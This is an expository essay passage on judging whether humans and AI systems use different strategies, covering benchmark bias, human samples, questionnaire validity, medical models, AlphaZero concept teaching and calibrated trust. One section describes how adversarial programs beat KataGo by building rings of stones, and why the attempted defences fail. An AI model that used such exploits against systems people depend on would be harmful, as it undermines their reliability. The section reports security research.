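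The selection of test items can create a performance gap between two equally accurate decision makers. Suppose each misses 200 of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent. A researcher who keeps only the 200 items that the first one missed will find that the first scores 0 per cent and the second 80 per cent. Puzzles that designers chose because current AI systems fail them have the same bias. They can show that the systems have a weakness, but not how people and machines compare on puzzles in general.

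### Which people?

A comparison also depends on who the humans are. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a study that put 195 medical questions from Reddit to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22 per cent of the answers physicians had posted on Reddit. The physicians were replying to strangers online and might have written quite differently to their own patients, so the result is little evidence of the best that physicians can do.

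Even large studies of ordinary people can disagree. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared two collections of human choices between gambles. In one, 446 people in university laboratories made choices on 150 pairs of gambles. In the other, online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made choices on more than 13,000 pairs. Thomas and colleagues trained neural networks on each collection to predict the percentage of choices that would go to a given gamble. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

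| The network learned from | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Laboratory choices, with noise added | 12 | 12 |
| Online choices | 14 | 11 |

The network trained on laboratory choices predicted laboratory participants better than online ones, and the network trained on online choices did the reverse. Although the online dataset was much larger, it did not produce a network that worked well for both groups. The online choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers' decisions were noisier. Adding to the laboratory-trained network the assumption that some participants guess and the rest choose less consistently accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

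Suppose that 95 per cent of attentive people choose the better of two gambles. If a fifth of the participants guess, the share for the whole group falls to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50, or 86 per cent. A machine that chose the better gamble 95 per cent of the time would match the attentive group but appear to differ from the mixed one, even though the attentive people in both groups weigh gambles the same way. The two collections mostly contained different gambles, so Thomas and colleagues had to compare the networks' predictions instead of people's choices on identical problems. A researcher with only one of the collections could have taken it to represent human behaviour in general.

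Abstract puzzles give a similar result. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC grid puzzles to two groups, with up to three attempts at each. Forty people recruited through a university solved about 90 per cent while an experimenter supervised them by video call. A group of 220 online workers solved about 80 per cent. The online workers had to switch between one screen with the examples and another with the answer grid, and their pay was lower but included a bonus for each correct answer. The ten-point gap could come from differences in the people, the screens, the pay or the supervision.

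Ahn and colleagues recruited 233 online workers but analysed only those who solved more than ten puzzles. They also dropped puzzles that someone attempted without looking at the examples. Both exclusions are sensible ways to remove people who weren't trying, but they raise the human average, and researchers seldom discard a model's worst runs in the same way.

Accuracy also varied widely between people and between puzzles. To measure how similarly people worked, Ahn and colleagues divided the number of edits two people shared by the total number of distinct edits they made. If one person makes 10 edits and another makes 12, and 8 are the same, the similarity is 8/14, or about 0.57. People's edits diverged more on the harder puzzles. But people who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid, sometimes after quite different sequences of edits. There may therefore be several human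 strategies and several typical human mistakes for a puzzle, so a machine that differs from the average person may still be doing what some people do.

Differences in overall skill can hide differences on particular questions, or seem to create them. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues addressed this problem with a method from educational testing. An item shows *differential item functioning* if test-takers from two groups have different chances of getting it right despite having equal overall ability. For example, people might get a question right 80 per cent of the time, while chatbots with the same total score get it right 40 per cent of the time. They used the method to find such questions for six chatbots, and had experts examine the questions. The method finds the questions where a difference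 in strategy is most likely, though a confusing diagram or an unfamiliar word could also produce a gap.

### Limits that produce a strategy

People and networks can have different internal limits even when they are tested under the same conditions. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, while a network may have no comparable limit. A strategy that discards useful information may therefore be the best one available to a person but a poor choice for a network. Psychologists call a strategy *computationally rational* if it is the best possible under such limits.

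Ramadan, Tang and colleagues tested this idea with an H-shaped maze in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025). A ball enters the middle of the crossbar and becomes invisible. It rolls left or right, then turns up or down, and stops at one of four exits. The participant hears a click when the ball enters the crossbar, when it turns and when it stops. The participant can see the lengths of the arms, and the ball moves at a constant speed, so the two intervals between the clicks are clues to its path.

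Suppose the ball would take 0.5 seconds to cross the left half of the crossbar and 0.75 seconds to cross the right. It would then take 0.625 seconds to travel either vertical arm on the left, and 0.375 or 0.875 seconds to travel those on the right. A participant judges the first interval to be 0.6 seconds and the second 0.87. The first is slightly nearer to the 0.5 seconds for the left half of the crossbar. But the second is far from the 0.625 seconds for the left arms and almost exactly matches the 0.875 seconds for the longer right arm, so the ball probably went right.

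A player with an *optimal* strategy compares all four complete paths and answers correctly. One with a *hierarchical* strategy chooses the left after the first interval, keeps to that choice, and has to guess between two equally poor exits. A player with a *counterfactual* strategy also begins with the left, but goes back and considers the right when neither exit on the left fits the second interval. A fourth strategy, which Ramadan and colleagues call *postdictive*, is to wait until the second interval is over and then choose the side whose two exits have the higher total fit. This can lose information. If the exits on one side score 0.9 and 0.1 for fit and those on the other score 0.5 and 0.5, the totals are equal, although one exit fits much better than the other three.

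Ramadan and colleagues first used a simpler maze to measure how precisely each participant judged time, so that they would not mistake poor timing for a poor strategy. The counterfactual model then predicted the choices of 47 people better than the other three models did. With perfect memory, it would give the same answers as the optimal model. The two differed because people recalled the first interval imperfectly when they went back to it.

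Eye movements in a laboratory version supported this account. Participants tended to look left or right early in a trial and sometimes switched sides later. They switched most often when the first decision had been hard, and more often when they had first looked towards the wrong side. Only four people took part in this version, so the main support for the account comes from the choices.

The researchers then trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, on the same task. Networks without added limits learned the optimal strategy and behaved quite unlike people. When the researchers restricted how much a network could process in parallel, it moved towards the hierarchical strategy. Limiting its memory changed how much it relied on going back. Networks reproduced human-like behaviour only when they had all three limits that the researchers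 had inferred from people: a bottleneck in parallel processing, a limited capacity to reconsider the other side, and noisy memory.

The match is less surprising because the researchers chose the limits after looking at people doing this task. It also covers only one maze and a few kinds of limit. But networks with only some of the limits fitted people less well, which is good evidence that the limits work together. The results also suggest that the four strategies are points on a continuum, so a small change in memory could shift a decision maker from one strategy towards another.

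People and the unrestricted networks therefore did use different strategies, but for a reason unrelated to understanding the maze. In such cases, saying that people and machines use different strategies is true but incomplete, because the difference might shrink or disappear if the machine had less memory or the person had pencil and paper.

### Does the score mean the same thing?

Even a perfectly matched test can measure different things in people and machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares using human tests on language models to putting a pulse monitor on a robot. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. On this view, treating a model's score on a personality or intelligence test as strong evidence of the human trait mistakes what kind of thing is being measured.

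Psychologists can check part of this with *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities to explain why some answers go together. People who enjoy company also tend to start conversations, but neither habit is a good predictor of whether they keep a tidy desk. A hidden quantity called extraversion would explain the first link. If a model's answers about company and conversation are unrelated, their total doesn't measure extraversion, even if it equals the human average.

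Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) made this comparison for personality questionnaires. They compared the hidden structure behind the answers of people and three language models, and concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in the models. Earlier studies had mostly compared average scores, which cannot reveal this problem.

The format of a questionnaire can also create an apparent trait. If agreeing always raises the trait score, someone who answers 4 on a five-point scale to every statement averages 4. If half of the statements are reversed, so that a 4 counts as a 2, the same person averages 3, the midpoint. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that much of what looks like personality in language models comes from the way researchers measure it. It adds that research on people still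 often uses questionnaires without reversed statements, so it may need the same check.

Neither result rules out stable dispositions in models. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, so a questionnaire designed for language models might find patterns that the human ones miss. The pulse analogy is also weaker for tests of ability than for tests of personality. A model that gets unfamiliar equations right has solved them, even if its score predicts its other abilities less well than the same score would for a person.

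### Two opposite biases

*Anthropomorphic bias* is the tendency to read human reasoning into a machine. Claude's explanation of its addition shows that a model can explain itself like a person without working like one. Human-like reasoning may still reasonably seem the simplest explanation, because language models learned from human writing, explain themselves in human terms, and often write more on problems that people find hard. People can also make the reverse inference, that because language models talk like people, people think like language models.

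In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who also worked on the altered-alphabet experiments, calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. Mitchell thinks researchers don't yet have adequate methods for measuring it, and proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. This is good advice even if AI is less alien than Mitchell believes, because researchers who study babies and animals cannot rely on what their subjects say about themselves and have long experience of mistakes like the one about Hans.

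Looking inside a network does not remove the bias. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a model may use distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate the pattern for such a distinction and show that it affects the answer without being able to name it. Yet the patterns they report are mostly familiar, such as a feature for Texas. A model that learned from human writing is likely to contain familiar patterns, but these are also the easiest to recognise, so their number is a poor guide to how human-like the rest of the network is.

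*Anthropocentric bias* is the opposite tendency, to treat any non-human route to an answer as a lack of real ability. A machine that used an unfamiliar method and succeeded across the full range of a task would have the ability, as Block's Martians do. This bias also has some basis, because many unfamiliar methods have turned out to be shortcuts that fail when the background or the alphabet changes, and people are the clearest example of an ability that carries over to new situations.

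The bias often comes with too flattering a picture of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation*, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced in 2013, for scoring non-human performance against an inflated idea of human competence. It argues that critics examine machine results sceptically but rarely apply the same scrutiny to the human results used for comparison. The grid puzzles show why both need it. When many people submit the same wrong grid, it is natural to say that they misunderstood the example in an understandable way, whereas a model that submitted that grid would be more likely to be accused of being unable to reason.

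A related mistake is to assume that a task requires the mechanism people use for it. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections, which return information from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found evidence that networks may not need them. This is not evidence against feedback in human vision, because different mechanisms can perform the same task.

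One researcher can have both biases, crediting a favourite system's successes to reasoning and blaming its failures on an unlucky prompt, while judging a rival system the opposite way. The best protection is to consider the same explanations for both sides of a comparison. For example, a correct answer might come from memory, and a mistake might come from a confusing question, whether the answer is a model's or a person's.

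### Checks before calling a difference one of strategy

A difference that remains after these checks is much more likely to reflect strategy. The checks that take less effort come first, since they will rule out many apparent differences.

1. **Repeat the test.** Give the same items to the same decision makers again, to see how much of the difference is noise.
2. **Compare the instructions.** Both sides should know what earns points and what costs them, and should have the same examples, practice and number of attempts.
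3. **Compare input and response options.** Where they can't be the same, vary them and see whether the gap changes.
4. **Find out how the items were chosen.** Items that one side is known to fail will exaggerate the gap.
5. **Examine the human sample.** Ask who the people were, why they would have tried hard, and whose results the researchers left out. Then compare the gap with the differences among people, preferably in a second sample.
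6. **Allow for overall skill.** Look for items on which people and machines of similar accuracy still differ.
7. **Check what the score measures.** Answers that go together in people may not do so in a machine.
8. **Test for limits on performance.** Name the limit that might explain the gap, such as memory or time, then remove it from one side or impose it on the other. If the gap closes, the limit explains it, though the limit may have worked by changing the strategy, as it did in the H-shaped maze.
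9. **Set the candidate strategies against each other.** Find an input, a process trace or an internal intervention for which they predict different results, and include at least one strategy that no person would use.

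## When a different strategy is an error and when it is a discovery

When a machine's strategy differs from a person's, it may be worse, like that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. It may be better, in which case people might learn from it. Or the difference may have no consequence, as when one person adds a column of figures from the top and another from the bottom. Chess may offer a less trivial example of this. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, received the same reward for a slow, roundabout win as for a fast one.

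Whether a different strategy is an error or a discovery depends on the goal and the conditions. For a person with two minutes left on the clock, a slow win would be a worse plan than a faster one.

### Four tests

One test is to compare outcomes that don't depend on human opinion. If experts' answers are the standard, every improvement a machine makes on them counts as an error. Games have results that nobody needs to judge, and some small games, such as Connect Four, have exact solutions. But a win doesn't prove that every move behind it was good. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked AlphaZero-style players against exact solutions and concluded that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play. It looked for positions that the player to move would have lost against best play but won because its opponent, a copy of itself, also made mistakes.

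Another test is to change the conditions, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. An opponent trained to find weaknesses is a harsher test. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents that were closely matched in direct play finished 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The result comes from only one training run against each agent.

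Finally, researchers can teach people the strategy and see whether their performance improves. Improvement is good evidence of a discovery. The strategy may still be better for a machine even if people don't improve, since it may require more memory than people have or faster calculation than they can do. Maia's predictions for players of different strengths allow a rough version of this test without teaching.

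### Better on average

A machine that scores higher than people isn't necessarily right wherever the two differ, even if the scores are accurate. People often skip such tests and argue that it must be. Suppose a doctor and a machine each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients. Both are right on 800 and both are wrong on 50. Only the machine is right on 100, and only the doctor is right on the other 50. The machine scores 90 per cent and the doctor 85, but the doctor is right in a third of their 150 disagreements. If the 50 patients that only the doctor diagnosed correctly all have the same illness, the machine could be wrong every time the two disagree about that illness.

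The argument gets stronger as the gap in accuracy widens. If the machine is right on 990 of 1,000 cases and the doctor on 600, the doctor can be right in at most 10 out of 410 disagreements. The argument still depends on the score measuring what users want and the test resembling the conditions of use.

In games, whether a strategy scores higher also depends on the opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of training agents for a card game. One method came first against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models), but finished near the bottom when the 20 trained agents played each other. Its agents had trained more against fixed opponents and less against copies of themselves, which seems to have made them better against unfamiliar play but somewhat worse against the other trained agents.

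### Asthma and pneumonia

A score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to help hospitals decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

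One readable rule that a program learned from the same records was that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The extra treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

Suppose 15 per cent of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, but they all receive intensive care and only 5 per cent die. Among other patients, who receive ordinary care, 10 per cent die. The records contain only the 5 and 10 per cent death rates. A model that rates asthma patients as safer predicts those records correctly, and would do equally well on new records from the same hospitals. But if the hospitals used the model to send asthma patients home, those patients would lose the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

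Death does not depend on human opinion, so the model would have passed if that were the only test. The asthma rule correctly predicted what would happen if nothing changed, but it was dangerous as a guide to whom to admit. The mistake was to treat the risk patients face with their usual treatment as the risk they would face without it.

The project's researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, but it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and some pairs of features, so doctors can inspect every contribution. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert could see this pattern and remove it.

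### Knee pain

Doctors knew enough to recognize the pneumonia model's error, but in other cases their own standard may be the weaker one. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays with a system from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

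Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. The network's scores accounted for 43 per cent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, compared with 9 per cent for the radiologists' grades. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

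The network was arguably right where it departed from the radiologists, because its predictions were judged against what patients felt. If Pierson and colleagues had trained it to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned the omissions in those grades too. The improvement also depended on training data from patients of varied racial and social backgrounds.

A network might narrow the gap by detecting signs of a patient's race in the image, so its scores are most convincing when they predict pain among patients of the same race. Even if the scores predict pain better, only a trial of treatment could show whether patients would benefit if surgeons used them to decide whom to operate on.

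### The ring that KataGo misses

The hardest case to classify comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. This took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

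The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, explains the trick. The adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

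A higher score doesn't always mean better play. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs, but the adversary isn't good at Go and loses to amateurs.

The trick doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves either. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

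Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer but very different in a few groups of units in the 26th. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same units in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This links those units to the weakness but doesn't show what rule they follow. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety by a local method that doesn't extend to large rings.

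This comparison is a little unfair to KataGo, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human professional. People may have weaknesses that such an attack would find. But amateurs quickly learn to recognise the threat of a ring, and KataGo loses to it even at settings where it would beat any of them. Its strategy is therefore better than a human's in ordinary positions and worse in positions with rings, so the two kinds of position should be judged separately.

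How much the weakness matters depends on how the program is used. KataGo came out in 2019, and players used it for years to study their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited the ring in that time. Such a weakness would matter much more where someone stood to gain by looking for it.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a modest amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

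In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program when the program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Continued training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo against it | 42% |
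| A new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network | 78% |

All three attackers used rings. The vision transformer misjudged large rings even though it lacks the small filters of KataGo's usual convolutional network, so those filters probably don't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

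The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each repaired program learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, but lost to variants with a larger ring or a different group of stones inside it. Human players find these variants no harder to handle than the original. This suggests the programs learned to deal with particular rings rather than the general threat. The latest network tested was KataGo's from May 2024, so later versions may have overcome the problem.

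### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess players have long copied engine moves one at a time. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find and teach the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. PNAS published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search that tries out the suggestions several moves deep. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and a worse line that it had rejected. They recorded the network's internal activity z at each step of both lines, then looked for a list of weights v such that the weighted sum

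v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

was higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected one. They also made as many of the weights as possible zero. For example, if the activity at one step is (3, 1, 5) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 6) on the rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) give 3 and 1, so only the first unit is needed. Such a list of weights is a candidate "concept", something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the condition.

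Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first checked whether each concept was *teachable*. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

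They then checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each list of weights from patterns in the network's activity, once on human games and once on AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, only 17 or 18 would survive both stages. "Novel" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might still know the idea.

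Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what those concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
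| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant, but call the study a proof of concept. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would still be gains about 5 per cent of the time. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general.

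The study counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer, so it measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than games won. One puzzle gives a more direct reason to think that AlphaZero had found something. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move next to Black's king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square, which looks like a waste of time. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. White comes out better only because the pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost.

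A person can depart from AlphaZero's choice of move without making a mistake. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero searches for the best play against any opponent, while a person can exploit one who is weaker, tired or short of time. In a tournament, a move that gives a tired opponent a difficult problem might be a better choice even if AlphaZero would not play it.

### Three losses first

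Even if people learn a machine's strategy, it may die out once the machine is gone. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, using a game in which players make ten moves through a network of nodes and each link adds or subtracts points. A player who always takes the best immediate reward earns at most 200 points a move, while a player who accepts three losses of 50 can reach links worth 400. The table compares the running totals when each plan is played as well as possible.

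| After move | Three losses first | Immediate gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −150 | 600 |
| 6 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 1,450 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 2,650 | 2,000 |

The better plan has a lower total reward than the alternative until the seventh move. A reinforcement learner found it in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. It looked no further ahead than people could, because it received only the rewards on the next links. Its advantage was experience. The people in the first generation practised on only six networks, and they also tended to avoid losses.

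The researchers then formed 30 chains of players, each with five generations of eight. In half of the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then attempted the same network themselves before moving on to new ones.

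In the 15 chains without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better plan, and it spread to four others. In nine of the 15 chains that began with machines, people in every later generation used the plan, while the other six chains lost it. Players in the last generation of the chains that began with machines were four steps from any machine, but they scored about 229 points more on average than those in the chains without machines. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the people in each generation wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, so many of them could state the strategy as well as copy it.

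This was clearly a discovery if the test is whether people improve, but Brinkmann and colleagues had designed the game to make a discovery possible. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help and could not pass on to others those that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers also discarded the roughly 9 per cent of networks in which taking immediate gains beat always seeking losses. Players who learned "take the losses first" therefore never met a case where that was bad advice. It would have been bad advice with six moves instead of ten, since the best possible total would be 1,050 points rather than 1,200.

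### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether people have learned from a machine. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and professionals have since trained with similar programs. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured the "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. It was fairly steady until 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since, close to the level of a strong Go program. AlphaGo therefore cannot have started the rise, but earlier, weaker programs may have contributed.

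Higher tension does not by itself mean better play, because random moves produced the most tension for most of the game, and among human players tension falls as skill rises. Cerioli and colleagues mention earlier research that links exposure to AI with better moves, which is more direct evidence that professionals have improved. But in their own results, human errors in evenly balanced positions become steadily more common through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the errors of a mixed group of Go programs seem to stay rare. Professionals may now be choosing some positions that a program can handle better than they can.

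## What a difference in strategy implies for trust

Go players who studied their games with KataGo mostly relied on it in positions it judged well, so its weakness against rings did them little harm. Trust in a learned policy is *warranted* when people rely on it where it succeeds and not where it fails. People can trust a policy too much, by acting on its mistakes, or too little, by ignoring good advice. A policy can deserve trust by this definition even if it works quite differently from a person. A difference in strategy matters because it affects where the policy succeeds and how well people can predict where it will succeed.

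A high test score isn't enough to justify trust in a model, because users choose what to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) distinguish a model's score on a fixed test from its performance in use. The test score is Σ p(x)t(x), where p(x) is question x's share of the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not. Performance in use is Σ h(x)t(x), where h(x) is x's share of the questions users ask that model.

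In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. On a test with equal numbers of questions on all three, the models would score 33 and 67 per cent. But suppose users know that the first model can do only arithmetic and wrongly assume that the second can do any mathematics. Given 100 questions of each kind, they would ask the first model only the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. They would ask the second model all 300 and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The higher-scoring model leaves them worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

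### The argument from human likeness

People often give a machine's resemblance to a person as a reason to trust it. The argument, "it reasons as we do, so we can trust it", has three premises:

1. On the cases tested, the machine reaches its answers by the procedure people use.
2. It will use the same procedure on the cases for which people want to rely on it.
3. People who use this procedure get those cases right.
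4. So the machine will get them right too.

The evidence for the first premise is usually indirect, such as similar mistakes or a familiar-sounding explanation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows how misleading such an explanation can be.

The second premise may be false even if the first is true. A person may add small numbers from memory and large ones on paper, and a network may also switch procedures on unfamiliar problems. Centaur behaved much like people in standard psychology tasks but much less so in a new one.

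The third premise fails wherever people make mistakes. A machine that added exactly as a tired clerk does would miss a carry as often as the clerk does. It could also do more damage, because a company might use the same machine in a thousand offices, while a thousand clerks would not all have the same weakness.

A defender of the argument can give up the third premise and reply that likeness makes failures easier to foresee. A supervisor who knows that a new clerk adds by the school method can't assume that the sums are right, but does know to check the long columns. KataGo's users had no such guidance about rings. This is a better argument than the original, because warranted trust requires knowing where a policy fails. But it still depends on the second premise, and people can also foresee failures without likeness. They know that burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, although the alarm doesn't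 detect fires the way people do.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

The reply also assumes that people are good at predicting which cases a system will get wrong. Someone who can do college physics can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic, so people may expect the same of a language model. Vafa and colleagues tested how well such expectations match a model's actual performance. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

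For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were fairly regular. BERT, a small language model, learned to predict from the text of the two questions whether a person would revise their expectations, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

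People's expectations were often mistaken. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 correctly tracked players' positions through a series of swaps in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question, but it got that question wrong. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. If b is the expected chance of success, a right answer adds b to the score and a wrong one adds α(1 − b), where α is higher when mistakes matter more. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it will be right, GPT-4 came last with 0.379,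 while the much smaller Alpaca led with 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

That conclusion needs some care because, with α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong. The two scores imply nearly the same average confidence on those questions, about 62 per cent for GPT-4 and 61 per cent for Alpaca. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model got wrong, so it doesn't show that Alpaca would be safer to use. A more serious problem is that people gave all these models a better than even chance on questions the models then got wrong. Users who have spent months with one model may predict it better than participants who saw a single answer.

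### Training networks on human judgements

Another approach is to make the machine more like the people who have to predict it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with judgements of similarity in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in 2025. People had looked at three pictures at a time and chosen the odd one out. The researchers adjusted the representations of a large vision model, the "teacher", to match these choices. They then used the teacher to judge a great many sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to match its judgements.

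Before this training, one network's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Afterwards, they were closer to those of other animals. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the networks matched the majority human choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time before training and 66 to 69 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and individual people matched the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time.

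The networks also became more reliable on other tasks. When they had to learn new categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. It also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as different kinds of animal within a category. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

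The change in the networks' uncertainty may matter most for trust. On pictures from very different categories, the original networks' uncertainty had little or no relation to how long people took to choose. After training, the correlation was about 0.5. A network that is unsure about the pictures people find hard is easier to supervise, although a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

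This is good evidence that learning from human judgements can make a network more reliable at things people do well. It gives less reason to expect improvement where people judge poorly, as with the radiologists' grades for knee arthritis. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because human judgement has flaws and contradictions.

### The value of different mistakes

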